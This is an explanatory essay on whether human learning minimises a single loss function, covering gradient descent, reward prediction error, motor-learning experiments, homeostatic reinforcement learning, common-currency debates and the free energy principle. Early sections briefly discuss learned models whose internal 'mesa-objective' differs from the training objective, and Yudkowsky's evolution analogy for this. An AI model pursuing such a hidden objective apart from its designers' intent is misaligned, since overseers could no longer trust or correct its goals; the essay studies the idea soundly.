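# Whether a person has one loss function: pain, pleasure and prediction error as training signals

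## What it would mean for a person to have a loss function

Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Loss Function?* defines a loss function as a measure of how far a machine learning model's predictions are from the correct values, expressed as a single number that grows as the model gets worse. Training changes the model to lower that number. People learn too, from pain, pleasure and events that differ from what they expected. Researchers in neuroscience, psychology and AI have asked whether human learning likewise raises or lowers one quantity in the brain, or whether several separate signals together shape what a person learns and does.

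An objective function is any rule that assigns a number to outcomes, and a loss function is an objective function whose value training reduces. A training signal is any quantity inside a brain or a model that changes what it learns.

### How training changes a model

A model with one adjustable number, or parameter, w, might predict how many minutes a walk will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w. If w starts at 10 and the training data hold a single walk of 2 kilometres that took 24 minutes, the model predicts 20 minutes, which is 4 too few. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. The slope of the loss at this point is −2 × 2 × 4 = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising w will lower the loss, so the training program raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size. Here the fraction is 0.05, so w becomes 10.8. The prediction is now 21.6 minutes and the loss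 is 5.76. Another step brings w to 11.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps take w towards 12, where the loss is zero. Large neural networks learn by much the same procedure, called gradient descent, but with billions of parameters.

After training, only the number 12 remains, and the finished model multiplies distances by it. The model contains no squared error and has no tendency to look for walks it can predict well. No one could work out from the 12 which loss the engineers had used, because the unsquared error is also smallest at 12.

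A more complicated model could contain some representation of its loss and act on it, but training does not guarantee this. As Evan Hubinger and colleagues explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), training selects a model by its output on the training data, regardless of any objective the model may use internally to produce that output. They call the objective set by the programmers the "base objective" and an objective that the trained model itself pursues a "mesa-objective". The two can differ as long as the model scores well in training.

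Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, traces much of the confusion here to four uses of the word "loss". It can mean the physical computation that runs during training and changes the network, or the mathematical function that idealises this computation and is used to prove theorems. People also say that a loss function "represents" a goal, such as writing good novels, and that an agent wants to minimise its loss. Turner would keep the word for the computation and the function. He would stop saying that a loss represents a goal, because this doesn't specify what we should expect to see. It could mean that only a good novel can score well, or that training on the score will produce a model that writes good novels. An agent that "wants low loss" might want a small number in a certain memory register, or it might want its predictions to come true, and it would behave differently in each case.

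The same distinctions apply to people. A mathematical function can fit a person's choices even if their neurons don't compute it, and if their neurons do compute it, the person still may not want its value to be low.

### Reward, value and two kinds of surprise

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, the learner receives a number called the reward at each step. Training tends to increase the long-run total of this reward, whereas it tends to reduce a loss. Punishment usually enters as negative reward. The value of a state is the total future reward that the learner can expect from there, with later reward counted for less. For example, a station platform may have high value to someone leaving on holiday, even though it offers very little reward itself.

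A learner has to estimate values from experience. A common method uses the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the learner leaves, r is the reward it receives on the way, V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it enters, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. When δ is positive, the outcome was better than estimated.

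Suppose a woman is walking down a street that she values at 4. She turns a corner and finds an open bakery, a state she values at 10. She hasn't eaten yet, so the reward r is 0. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error δ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. If she corrects her estimates by a fifth of each error, the value of the street rises from 4 to 5. She then eats the bread, which brings a reward of 10, and expects nothing further. Now δ is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so her estimate doesn't change even though the reward is large.

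Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, use the example of a drive home from work. A driver leaving the highway expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and he can correct his estimate immediately. If he had waited until he got home, he would have found that the rest of the trip took 23 minutes, an error of 8. The "rewards" in this example are elapsed minutes, which the driver doesn't enjoy. The formula works for any quantity that accumulates over time, so the word "reward" in an equation is not evidence of pleasure.

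Reward learning also involves a loss. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman explains in *Subjective functions* (2025) that this method learns value estimates by lowering the average squared δ. The learner therefore has two objective functions, one for adjusting its estimates to shrink the error and one for making choices that tend to raise reward. A person who learned this way would have a loss function in the strict sense even if they never wanted to avoid surprises.

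A sensory prediction error is the difference between what someone sensed and what they predicted, regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad. People have one when they step in the dark for a stair that isn't there. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, separated it from the reward prediction error. Volunteers held the handle of a robotic arm, hidden under a screen, and shot a cursor through a target 10 centimetres away. The experimenters gradually rotated the cursor's path relative to the hand, up to 8 degrees. One group could see the cursor. Another saw only whether the target exploded, which signalled success. Both groups changed the direction of their reach by about the same amount, 7.63 and 7.49 degrees. The volunteers then pointed with the left hand to where the right hand had just been. Those who had seen the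 cursor pointed 8.8 degrees to the left of the right hand's actual position, while those who had learned from success and failure showed no significant shift.

So two kinds of learning produced the same change in movement, but only sensory error altered the brain's prediction of where the hand would be. A later study with a similar design, *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, found that learning from sensory error also left larger after-effects.

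Reducing one of the two errors can even increase the other. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, followed up an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer in which a cursor veered 45 degrees to one side. The experimenters told participants to cancel the rotation by aiming 45 degrees to the other side of the target. This worked almost perfectly at first, but over many trials the reaches drifted off the target in the direction of the instructed aim. Taylor and Ivry attribute the drift to an automatic process that was closing the gap between where people aimed and where the cursor appeared, even though the gap was harmless and closing it moved the cursor away from the target. With more practice, participants adjusted their aim and regained their accuracy.

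These experiments tested only how people aim a hand, and having two error signals does not by itself mean having two ultimate objectives. In Izawa and Shadmehr's model, a learner uses both errors to maximise reward. The drift is harder to reconcile with a single objective, because one error shrank while the score got worse. But a mechanism that increases reward in ordinary life might still reduce it in a laboratory.

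### Four things the phrase could name

"A person's loss function" could mean what natural selection favoured in that person's ancestors, the signals that change the brain during a lifetime, or the goals the person pursues. It could also mean what the person feels, if people learn by moving away from pain and towards pleasure. These meanings are easy to confuse because they agree in simple cases. For example, a hungry person who eats a meal gets food the body needs, learns where to find more, achieves a goal and feels pleasure.

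They differ when somebody who is already full eats cake. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Metabolism Research studied this in mice, and Max Planck Society's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain* reports that completely sated mice still ate sugar. According to Michigan Public's *Why there's always room for dessert, according to brain science* (2025), they took in six times as many calories from a sugary second course as from ordinary chow. The neurons that produce satiety are also behind this, because they release beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, when a full mouse eats sugar. When researchers blocked the opioid pathway, full mice stopped eating the extra sugar, but hungry mice ate as before. The release began when the mice merely perceived the sugar, and it also occurred in mice that had never tasted any. Brain scans of human volunteers who received a sugar solution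 through a tube showed a response in the same region.

According to the lead researcher, Henning Fenselau, selection favoured eating sugar whenever it was available, because it is rare in nature and supplies quick energy. In a town full of bakeries, the same appetite may not be good for the eater's health. *Endogenous opioids in the nucleus accumbens promote approach to high-fat food* describes the preference for sweet and fatty food in general as one that may once have been adaptive but now very likely contributes to obesity and diabetes.

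The signal in the brain is the opioid release, which happens whether or not the cake benefits the eater. In the mice, it drove eating in the moment. Given how reward usually works, it is reasonable to guess that the release also teaches an animal to come back for more, but that is a separate claim.

The diner may be pursuing something else. He may refuse the cake because he is trying to lose weight, or take a slice to please his host. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives a starker example, his own avoidance of heroin. His reward circuitry would assign the drug a very high value if he tried it, but he has learned not to want to try it. Someone who studied only that circuitry would get his values wrong.

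Gershman cites a 1981 study by Rolls and colleagues in which a food became less pleasant as people ate more of it. By the end of a meal, a diner may get hardly any pleasure from the food and his stomach may hurt, but his plan to lose weight hasn't changed.

The signals that change the brain are the closest thing a person has to a loss in the engineer's sense. It is unsettled what overall objective they serve. *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a panel paper, describes the brain's objective function as "largely unknown" and says there are probably several objectives in different regions.

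### Natural selection as an outer loss

Some writers look for the single loss function in evolution. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer loss, such as death or failure to reproduce, that trains and constrains the fast inner loss an animal uses to learn. The outer loss is accurate but carries very little information. Branwen compares it to running a company where the only feedback on millions of decisions is one bit, whether the company goes bankrupt. Adam Marblestone observes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that an animal can't learn from its own death, so brains reward intermediate things such as food, warmth and play.

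Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, draws a warning from this. He treats inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes by having offspring and by helping others who carry them) as the outer loss function that shaped humans. He points out that humans did not come to pursue fitness, and gives their invention of contraception as an example.

Kaj Sotala quotes and disputes this argument in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He agrees that people do not explicitly aim at fitness, but objects that fitness was never a fixed loss function, because what counts as fit depends on the environment. Pale peppered moths did well in England until factory soot blackened some cities. Dark moths then did better, until the air cleared and the pale ones came back. Similarly, some bacteria produce a toxin along with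 an antidote to it. Once every surviving rival is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection acts against it. Selection then acts against the antidote too, until hardly any bacteria are protected and the toxin is useful again.

Sotala also imagines breeding moths for paleness. In his example, the gene variant for pale wings has a fitness of 45 and the variant for dark wings has a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was, so Sotala argues that it would be odd to say the breeder was optimising for fitness.

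In the discussion thread *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a critic grants that fitness is not a single fixed thing but thinks the comparison with machine learning still holds. The critic argues that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, would also have faced changing opponents in training, so that a tactic that worked early on stopped working later. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout, while the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins reliably, and then for losing.

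The critic is right that one can always write fitness as the same formula, a count of gene copies. But which traits raise that count depends on the environment, and the formula plays no part in how any particular brain learns. Even if selection had one constant target, it would not follow that a person has one.

Four positions try to describe what does operate within a lifetime. The first is that one reward sums up everything a person seeks, and the second is that people minimise prediction error. The third, which Marblestone and colleagues proposed in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), is that many signals train different parts of the brain. The fourth is that people make their own objectives, which includes both Gershman's proposal and the theory of values in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Supporters of these positions disagree about whether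 several signals can be combined into one number, whether pain and pleasure are two ends of one scale, whether the brain sends one prediction error or several, and how felt pleasure relates to learning.

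## The view that one reward sums up everything a person seeks

Someone who is both thirsty and exhausted can't walk to the kitchen and stay in bed at the same time, so they have to weigh water against rest. A fixed ranking of needs can't explain how they choose, because people will put up with a little thirst for a long rest, and with a little tiredness when they are very thirsty. Supporters of a single objective conclude that the brain converts every need into one quantity, which they often call a common currency, and picks the action expected to yield the most of it.

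*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) describes the "How else?" argument for a common currency. Without one, the brain would have to store the trade-off between every pair of goods in every amount, and revise these trade-offs whenever a good changed, for instance when a food stopped bringing its usual benefits.

A currency also has to measure how much better one option is than another. Werbos, in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, explains how the mathematician John von Neumann made these differences measurable. Most people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing. If many of them choose a guaranteed hamburger over a coin flip between steak and nothing, then for those people hamburger lies more than halfway up the scale from nothing to steak.

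Werbos, an engineer who did early work on training neural networks, thinks the brain learns to maximise one such utility function. On this view, ordinary goals are subgoals that serve it. He says people still do many stupid things because they have limited computing power and start from a poor position, which is also why they never learn to play perfect chess. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Without an independent way to identify the utility function, a defender of the theory can blame any bad choice on the brain's limits.

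In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2012) applies the argument to learning as well as choice. He accepts that animals probably have several objectives, but writes that "they can be lumped into a single criterion with appropriate weightings" because one brain makes the decisions that affect them all. Evolution may have set these weightings. One part of the criterion rewards good prediction, which accounts for curiosity. Another rewards things like food and directs the brain's attention to what matters for survival. Like Sotala, Bengio notes that survival isn't a fixed target.

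The inference from how a person chooses to how she learns needs more support. When she acts, something must resolve the conflict between her needs, but the signals that trained her brain may never have been added together. For instance, Taylor and Ivry's volunteers corrected a harmless sensory error in a way that worsened their aim, and they needed many trials to overcome this effect.

### Whether a simple reward could produce a mind

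In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) make the bolder claim that intelligence and its various abilities can be understood as ways of maximising reward. A squirrel that only wants to keep its hunger down still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff rivals who might steal them. Its perception, memory and social intelligence would all develop to serve that one goal.

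Silver and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero got better at all of them by maximizing this one reward. Silver and colleagues think that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead a capable agent to study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

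Silver and colleagues' claim differs from the older "reward hypothesis", which is that a reward can express any goal. Their claim is about the abilities that result from pursuing a reward. They still use a single number to express the goal, and they note that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute that one number is sufficient. A single number can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

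The argument in *Reward is enough* limits what it can show about people. Silver and colleagues say that a squirrel would develop much the same abilities if it maximised its survival time or its number of offspring, or minimised its pain. If so, no one can tell from a person's abilities which reward trained them, or whether there was only one. The paper also counts the agent's body as part of the environment that supplies the reward, and doesn't explain how a body would produce it.

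### Reward as relief of bodily needs

A program that plays a video game receives its score directly, but an animal that eats an apple gets a taste and, later, a change in blood sugar, and its brain has to work out how good that was. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a solution. The body keeps variables such as temperature, water and glucose near their targets. If hᵢ is the current level of variable i and h*ᵢ is its target, the animal's total drive is

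D = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

That is, take the gap for each variable, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose both exponents are 2, so that D is the straight-line distance from the target. A woman is short of 3 units of water and 4 units of food, so D is √(9 + 16) = 5. If she drinks until her water reaches its target, D falls to 4 and her reward is 1. If she first eats until her food reaches its target, D falls to 3 and her reward is 2. The same drink then lowers D from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. The drink is three times as rewarding once she is no longer hungry, even though she is just as thirsty.

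Either order brings a total reward of 5, because the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A route that took her close to starvation would bring the same total. Discounting later rewards removes this problem. If Dₜ is the drive at step t and γ is less than 1, then

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The left side is the total discounted reward. Since the starting drive D₀ is fixed, that total can rise only if the discounted sum of later drives on the right falls. An animal that maximised reward would therefore behave like one that kept its body as close as possible to its targets. Keramati and Gutkin, who prove the same result for continuous time, think this equivalence may be why animals discount the future.

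With both exponents at 2, each unit of water gives a reward of 1 once the woman's food is at its target, however thirsty she is. To fit real behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin instead need n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1. With n at 4 and m at 2, and no hunger, D is the square of the water deficit. If she is 3 units short, the first unit of water lowers D from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5, the second gives 3 and the third gives 1. She would also avoid risk, because one certain unit gives 5, whereas a coin toss between two units and nothing gives 8 half the time, or 4 on average. Hunger still lowers the reward from water. Drinking to the target gives 9 if her food is at its target, but only about 2.4 if she is 4 units short of food.

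Animals do behave in these ways. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier or the portions are larger. A shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

The model can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, this response earns reward because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

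Another experiment is harder to explain as relief of a need. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, even though both routes relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much relief is coming, and computes the reward from that estimate. On this account, animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate the relief.

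If the estimates are biased, however, maximising reward no longer keeps the body stable. This possibility makes the sated mice that went on eating sugar a difficult case. In the model, going past a target is punishing, so a full animal should stop unless its brain misjudges what the sugar will do. The mice may have misjudged it, but to check, researchers would have to measure drive separately from behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the model to salt appetite, says it is unclear how to do this. The brain activity that might reflect drive might instead reflect the state of the body.

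The formula also assumes a common scale for different needs. A shortage of 3 units of water counts for less than a shortage of 4 units of food only because of the size of the units. Evolution could have set that scale, just as Keramati and Gutkin suggest it set the exponents and the targets, but then the scale would settle much of the comparison between food and water before the formula is applied.

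### Goals beyond the body

People pursue many goals besides keeping their glucose and temperature steady. Juechems and Summerfield extend the model by proposing that people learn further targets, for example for their finances, their health or their moral worth. The value of an action is then how much closer it brings them to their targets. A student who decides to become a lawyer can choose between studying tonight and seeing her friends by working out which would bring her closer to law school, without comparing every possible future. People may have a target even for money. Some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, although customers are plentiful and fares are high.

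Juechems and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payoff depended on whichever animal the player had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Players gave about equal weight to how many animals were on offer and which animal they had fewer of. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, activity tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of how many animals the player had. As Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge, though, the rules made balance profitable, and the animals were all exchanged for money in the end.

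Juechems and Summerfield only partly support the single-objective view. In their model, the brain keeps a separate record of each gap and gets a single number when it compares the overall distance before and after an action. They also suggest that people may just attend to whichever need is greatest. The drive formula allows for this, since D nearly equals the largest gap when both exponents are equal and very large. The woman who is short of 3 units of water and 4 of food then has a drive of about 4, and drinking gives her almost no reward until she has eaten.

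They also concede that people do some things just because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full.

### What the currency might be

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed in 1992 that pleasure is the common currency people use to compare food, warmth and rest. In his account, how pleasant each one is depends on what the body needs, so a person who enjoys a cold shower when overheated would hate it when shivering.

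The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar case for valence, the good or bad aspect that pains, pleasures, emotions and moods share. In *Valence and Value* (2017), he argues that valence is a single natural kind, a category found in nature rather than created by language, and that it seems to help motivate every sort of intentional action. According to his *On Valence* (2023), people respond to each option they imagine with some degree of valence, and they generally choose the one that ranks highest. If an outcome has more or less valence than they expected, they value similar outcomes more or less in future. Valence also affects what they notice. Carruthers doesn't equate valence with felt pleasantness, because it can do all this unconsciously.

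If Carruthers is right, grief and a stubbed toe share a component that plays the same role in both. But people could compare everything on one scale without wanting only one thing. Carruthers discusses a rival theory in which valence is a command about an experience, "more of this!" or "less of this!". He says that if valence drives all decisions, this theory implies that people always act to get certain experiences for themselves. In his own theory, valence represents how good or bad something is. A father who dreads his child running into the road could then be responding to the danger to the child, not just trying to get rid of the dread.

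Carruthers prefers the term "common scale" to "common currency" because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence.

Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, review evidence that the brain has such a scale. They start from choices between options that differ in kind, such as watching a film or playing tennis, where "more is better" doesn't help. The main candidate for the scale's location is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex together with part of the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Activity there, and in the ventral striatum deeper in the brain, increases with the value people place on money, food, attractive faces and other goods. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which disputes the idea of a common currency, one experiment found activity that tracked the rate at which people traded money for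 the sight of attractive faces.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes recordings from monkeys choosing between juices, in which separate groups of orbitofrontal neurons encoded the value of a juice on offer, the juice chosen and the value of the chosen juice. Electrical stimulation of the region can bias the choice, which suggests that these signals contribute to it.

### Whether people need values to choose

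In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that these signals are values at all. They define value as a number for the worth of one item, on a scale that applies to every kind of good and doesn't shift with the alternatives. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such a number when it has to, but deny that it usually does.

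Many choices don't require a single scale of value. Someone who needs to get across town will choose a car over an orange without assigning a value to either. A person looking for a flat may take the cheapest, or compare the flats on one feature at a time and pick the one that is best on the most features. Some of these rules can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of fixed values could produce.

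Hayden and Niv also point to an early study of orbitofrontal neurons in which the response to a reward was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse. If the neurons had already compared the two rewards, their activity can't be an input to that comparison. Later studies found more stable responses in some cases, but Hayden and Niv say that most findings fit a relative code. They propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge no one had tried. If the neurons encode value, two cues that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as a single cue that promises 0.2.

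They think people often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some reinforcement learning programs adjust only their tendency to take each action, and such a program might finish with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always take the third action, which is tied for best. But those numbers don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

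An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its pair. People who had stored a value for each option on a common scale would have chosen the rewarding one.

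Sripada replies that the common currency can be used before the choice. To arrive at 0, 0, 1 and 0, the program had to compare how much juice followed each action, which required a single scale of reward. It could then discard the scale, just as the walking-time model kept no trace of its loss. Palminteri's result is compatible with this, because a learner with a single reward scale could come to expect punishment in one setting. Escaping the punishment would then be better than expected, which would strengthen the choice that led to the escape.

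Sripada answers the point about shortcuts in a similar way. A person who takes the cheapest flat without calculating its overall value still had to decide that price was a good enough guide. He cites evidence that people learn which shortcuts work in which situations, taking account of the time and effort they save. He thinks people can also settle conflicts between brain systems this way. One system might score option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only selects B. These outputs aren't comparable, but the person can still judge which system to trust more, given its past accuracy, speed and effort. In experiments by Kool and colleagues, people relied more on effortful planning when the stakes were higher, but only if planning improved their results.

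The two sides disagree less about training than about choice. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning models presuppose rewards that can be added together, and Sripada agrees that people often choose without consulting a total. Training matters more to whether a person has one loss function, and there Sripada's argument is stronger for any one reinforcement learning system. But such a system needs a single reward because engineers define the problem that way. Sripada himself describes a brain with several systems that learn in different ways, and choosing which of them to trust doesn't require that the same reward trained them all.

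## The view that people minimise prediction error

A reinforcement learner has to learn what to expect, and it also needs a reward to pursue. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle has no separate reward. In his theory, perceiving, acting and wanting all reduce one quantity, which is roughly the mismatch between what a creature's model of the world predicts and what the creature senses. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, explains that people can reduce the mismatch by changing their minds, as when someone who mistook a frog for an apple looks again, or by changing their surroundings, as when someone who finds a room too warm opens a window.

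### Surprise and free energy

"Surprise" in this theory is a number, −ln p(o), where o is what the creature senses and p(o) is the probability that its model gave to sensing it. A certain event has a surprise of 0, and the number grows as events become less likely. To calculate p(o) exactly, a brain would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation, which is rarely feasible. Friston proposes that it lowers a related quantity instead, the free energy:

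F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden cause of the sensation, q(s) is what the creature currently believes about that cause, and p(s|o) is what it ought to believe, given its model and what it sensed. D measures how far apart q(s) and p(s|o) are. D is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, which is why *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* calls it an upper bound on surprise. The two terms are hard to calculate separately, but their sum depends only on the creature's beliefs and its model.

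Suppose a hiker thinks there is a 0.1 chance of a snake in the grass beside her. A snake would rattle with probability 0.9, and without a snake the wind would make the same sound with probability 0.1. When she hears a rattle, p(o) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so her surprise is 1.71. By the rules of probability, she should now think there is a 0.5 chance of a snake. If she keeps her belief at 0.1, her free energy is 2.08. If she changes it to 0.5, her free energy falls to 1.71, and no other belief can make it lower.

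She can also change what she hears. Her original model gave silence a probability of 0.82, which is a surprise of only 0.20, so she might back away until the rattling fades. But covering her ears would also bring silence. The theory can explain why she backs away rather than covers her ears only if she also expects other things, such as remaining unhurt.

Friston's followers call this use of action "active inference", and they apply it even to simple movements. According to *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017), the brain predicts the sensations that a movement would produce. Muscle sensors detect that the actual sensations differ from the predicted ones, and reflexes move the limb until the two match.

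### Wants as built-in expectations

Suppose a person's brain expects a normal body temperature with probability 0.9 and an abnormal one with probability 0.1. The surprise is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, when the temperature is normal and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, when it is abnormal. A brain that reduces surprise will therefore act as though its loss were about 2.20 higher at an abnormal temperature, and the person will shiver, sweat or look for a coat. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of expectations that natural selection could have built in.

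These expectations can also put different needs on a common scale. If the brain gives normal blood sugar a probability of 0.8 and low blood sugar 0.2, low blood sugar adds 1.39 to surprise. This is less than a chill adds, so a chill matters more than hunger. If temperature and blood sugar are independent, their probabilities multiply and their surprises add up. The probabilities determine how much each need counts, as the units do in Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula, and the theory likewise needs an account of where they come from.

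A person who plans ahead has to score sensations she hasn't had yet. Active inference does this with a second quantity, the expected free energy of a plan. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) explains that plans score worse if they lead away from preferred states or into situations where observations would be hard to interpret, and better if they would teach the agent something. A hungry visitor to an unfamiliar town might therefore walk away from the nearest restaurants to find a map. Reinforcement learning programs often need an extra bonus to make them explore, but in active inference the same formula produces both exploration and the pursuit of food.

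### Pleasure as falling error

In 2019 Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, proposed that human values ultimately consist of prediction error. He pictured the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, like thermostats, each of which predicts its input. A system sends a positive signal when its error is small and a negative one when its error is large, and people call the resulting experiences good and bad. This would explain why familiar things feel comfortable and why people whose behaviour is hard to predict seem creepy. Worley hoped that researchers could one day use this idea to read values from the brain, which would involve less guesswork than inferring them from behaviour.

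But solitary confinement is predictable and miserable, while an unexpected visit from a friend can be delightful. Van de Cruys's earlier account handles such cases better because it ties pleasure to how fast errors shrink, not to how small they are. On this account, a person whose error falls from 10 to 6 feels good, and one whose error rises from 1 to 2 feels bad, even though the second person's error is still much smaller. Food is more pleasant to a hungry person because it removes a larger error.

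People reduce small prediction errors all the time, for instance when they walk down a street, and feel little. Van de Cruys therefore adds an idea from the psychologists Carver and Scheier, that people also learn how fast to expect their errors to shrink. Carver and Scheier compare the error to the distance to a destination, its rate of change to speed, and a change in that rate to acceleration. Strong emotion comes from progress faster or slower than expected. A joke, for example, creates a sudden puzzle that seems hard to resolve, and then the punchline resolves it at once. Someone who expects too much progress may be unhappy while doing well.

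This account also explains why people look for things they can't yet predict. In experiments that Van de Cruys cites, infants looked longest at patterns of medium complexity, and 18-month-old toddlers paid more attention to a grammar they could learn than to one they couldn't. Monkeys worked for cues that signalled what reward was coming, although the cues didn't change the reward. These results fit his theory, but they also fit Bengio's suggestion that information is one of several things that brains find rewarding.

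Pain is harder to explain, because a patient who knows exactly when the needle will go in still feels pain. Van de Cruys answers that tissue damage violates the body's expectation of staying intact, which warning cannot revise. A headache that stays the same all afternoon is also a problem, because it still hurts even though its error has stopped rising. He could say that the sufferer expected it to ease, but then he would need another expectation to explain why it hurts.

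Van de Cruys concludes that the brain compares prediction errors only within one kind of activity. He repeats a warning from robotics researchers about a robot that first tries to predict a leaf in the wind and then turns to a blank wall. Its error would fall sharply, and it would count this as great progress despite learning nothing. If he is right, pleasure and displeasure derive from many separate prediction errors rather than from one total. He thinks the pleasure helps people decide whether to continue with an activity or switch to another, and that they don't try to maximise it.

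### The dark room

If people minimise prediction error, it seems they should sit in a dark, silent room, where little would surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in a dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston's reply, now the standard one, is that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. A creature that evolved in such conditions, as some cave animals did, would find the room easy to predict. A person's model predicts light, food and a changing world, so staying in the room for long would surprise her, and she would leave.

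The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again in a 2024 book. Lundh thinks the reply defeats it, and adds that people who minimise expected free energy have a reason to turn on the light, because seeing the room resolves their uncertainty about it.

The reply explains how someone who minimises surprise could leave the room, but only by putting the reason for leaving into her model. Thornton, an information theorist, argues that the theory can accommodate any behaviour if it allows any model, but predicts that people will seek out dark rooms if the model can only be a record of how often sensations occur.

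He imagines four robots that are supposed to film a football match. All of them minimise surprise and see a pink blob, which is an elephant on the pitch. The first expects to see solid objects, so it tries to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects checked textures, so it wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth understands football and flees from the elephant.

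Clark, a philosopher, answers that selection would remove robots whose expectations didn't suit their job. Friston goes further and says that for each environment there is one model with the lowest average free energy. Clark doubts this, because many species live in different ways in the same wood, and it is unclear which would be the best. Selection may well explain where built-in expectations come from, but what it favoured in a person's ancestors can differ from what her brain pursues, as the example of contraception showed.

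### Whether an expectation can be a want

Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw ask whether, on this view, someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be a very improbable state for her. Van de Cruys replies that she never stopped expecting to be well fed and to provide for her family. This reply works only if some expectations persist despite contrary evidence. If a man had a fever nine days out of ten and his brain learned from this, it would come to give fever a probability of 0.9, and health would then produce more prediction error than fever.

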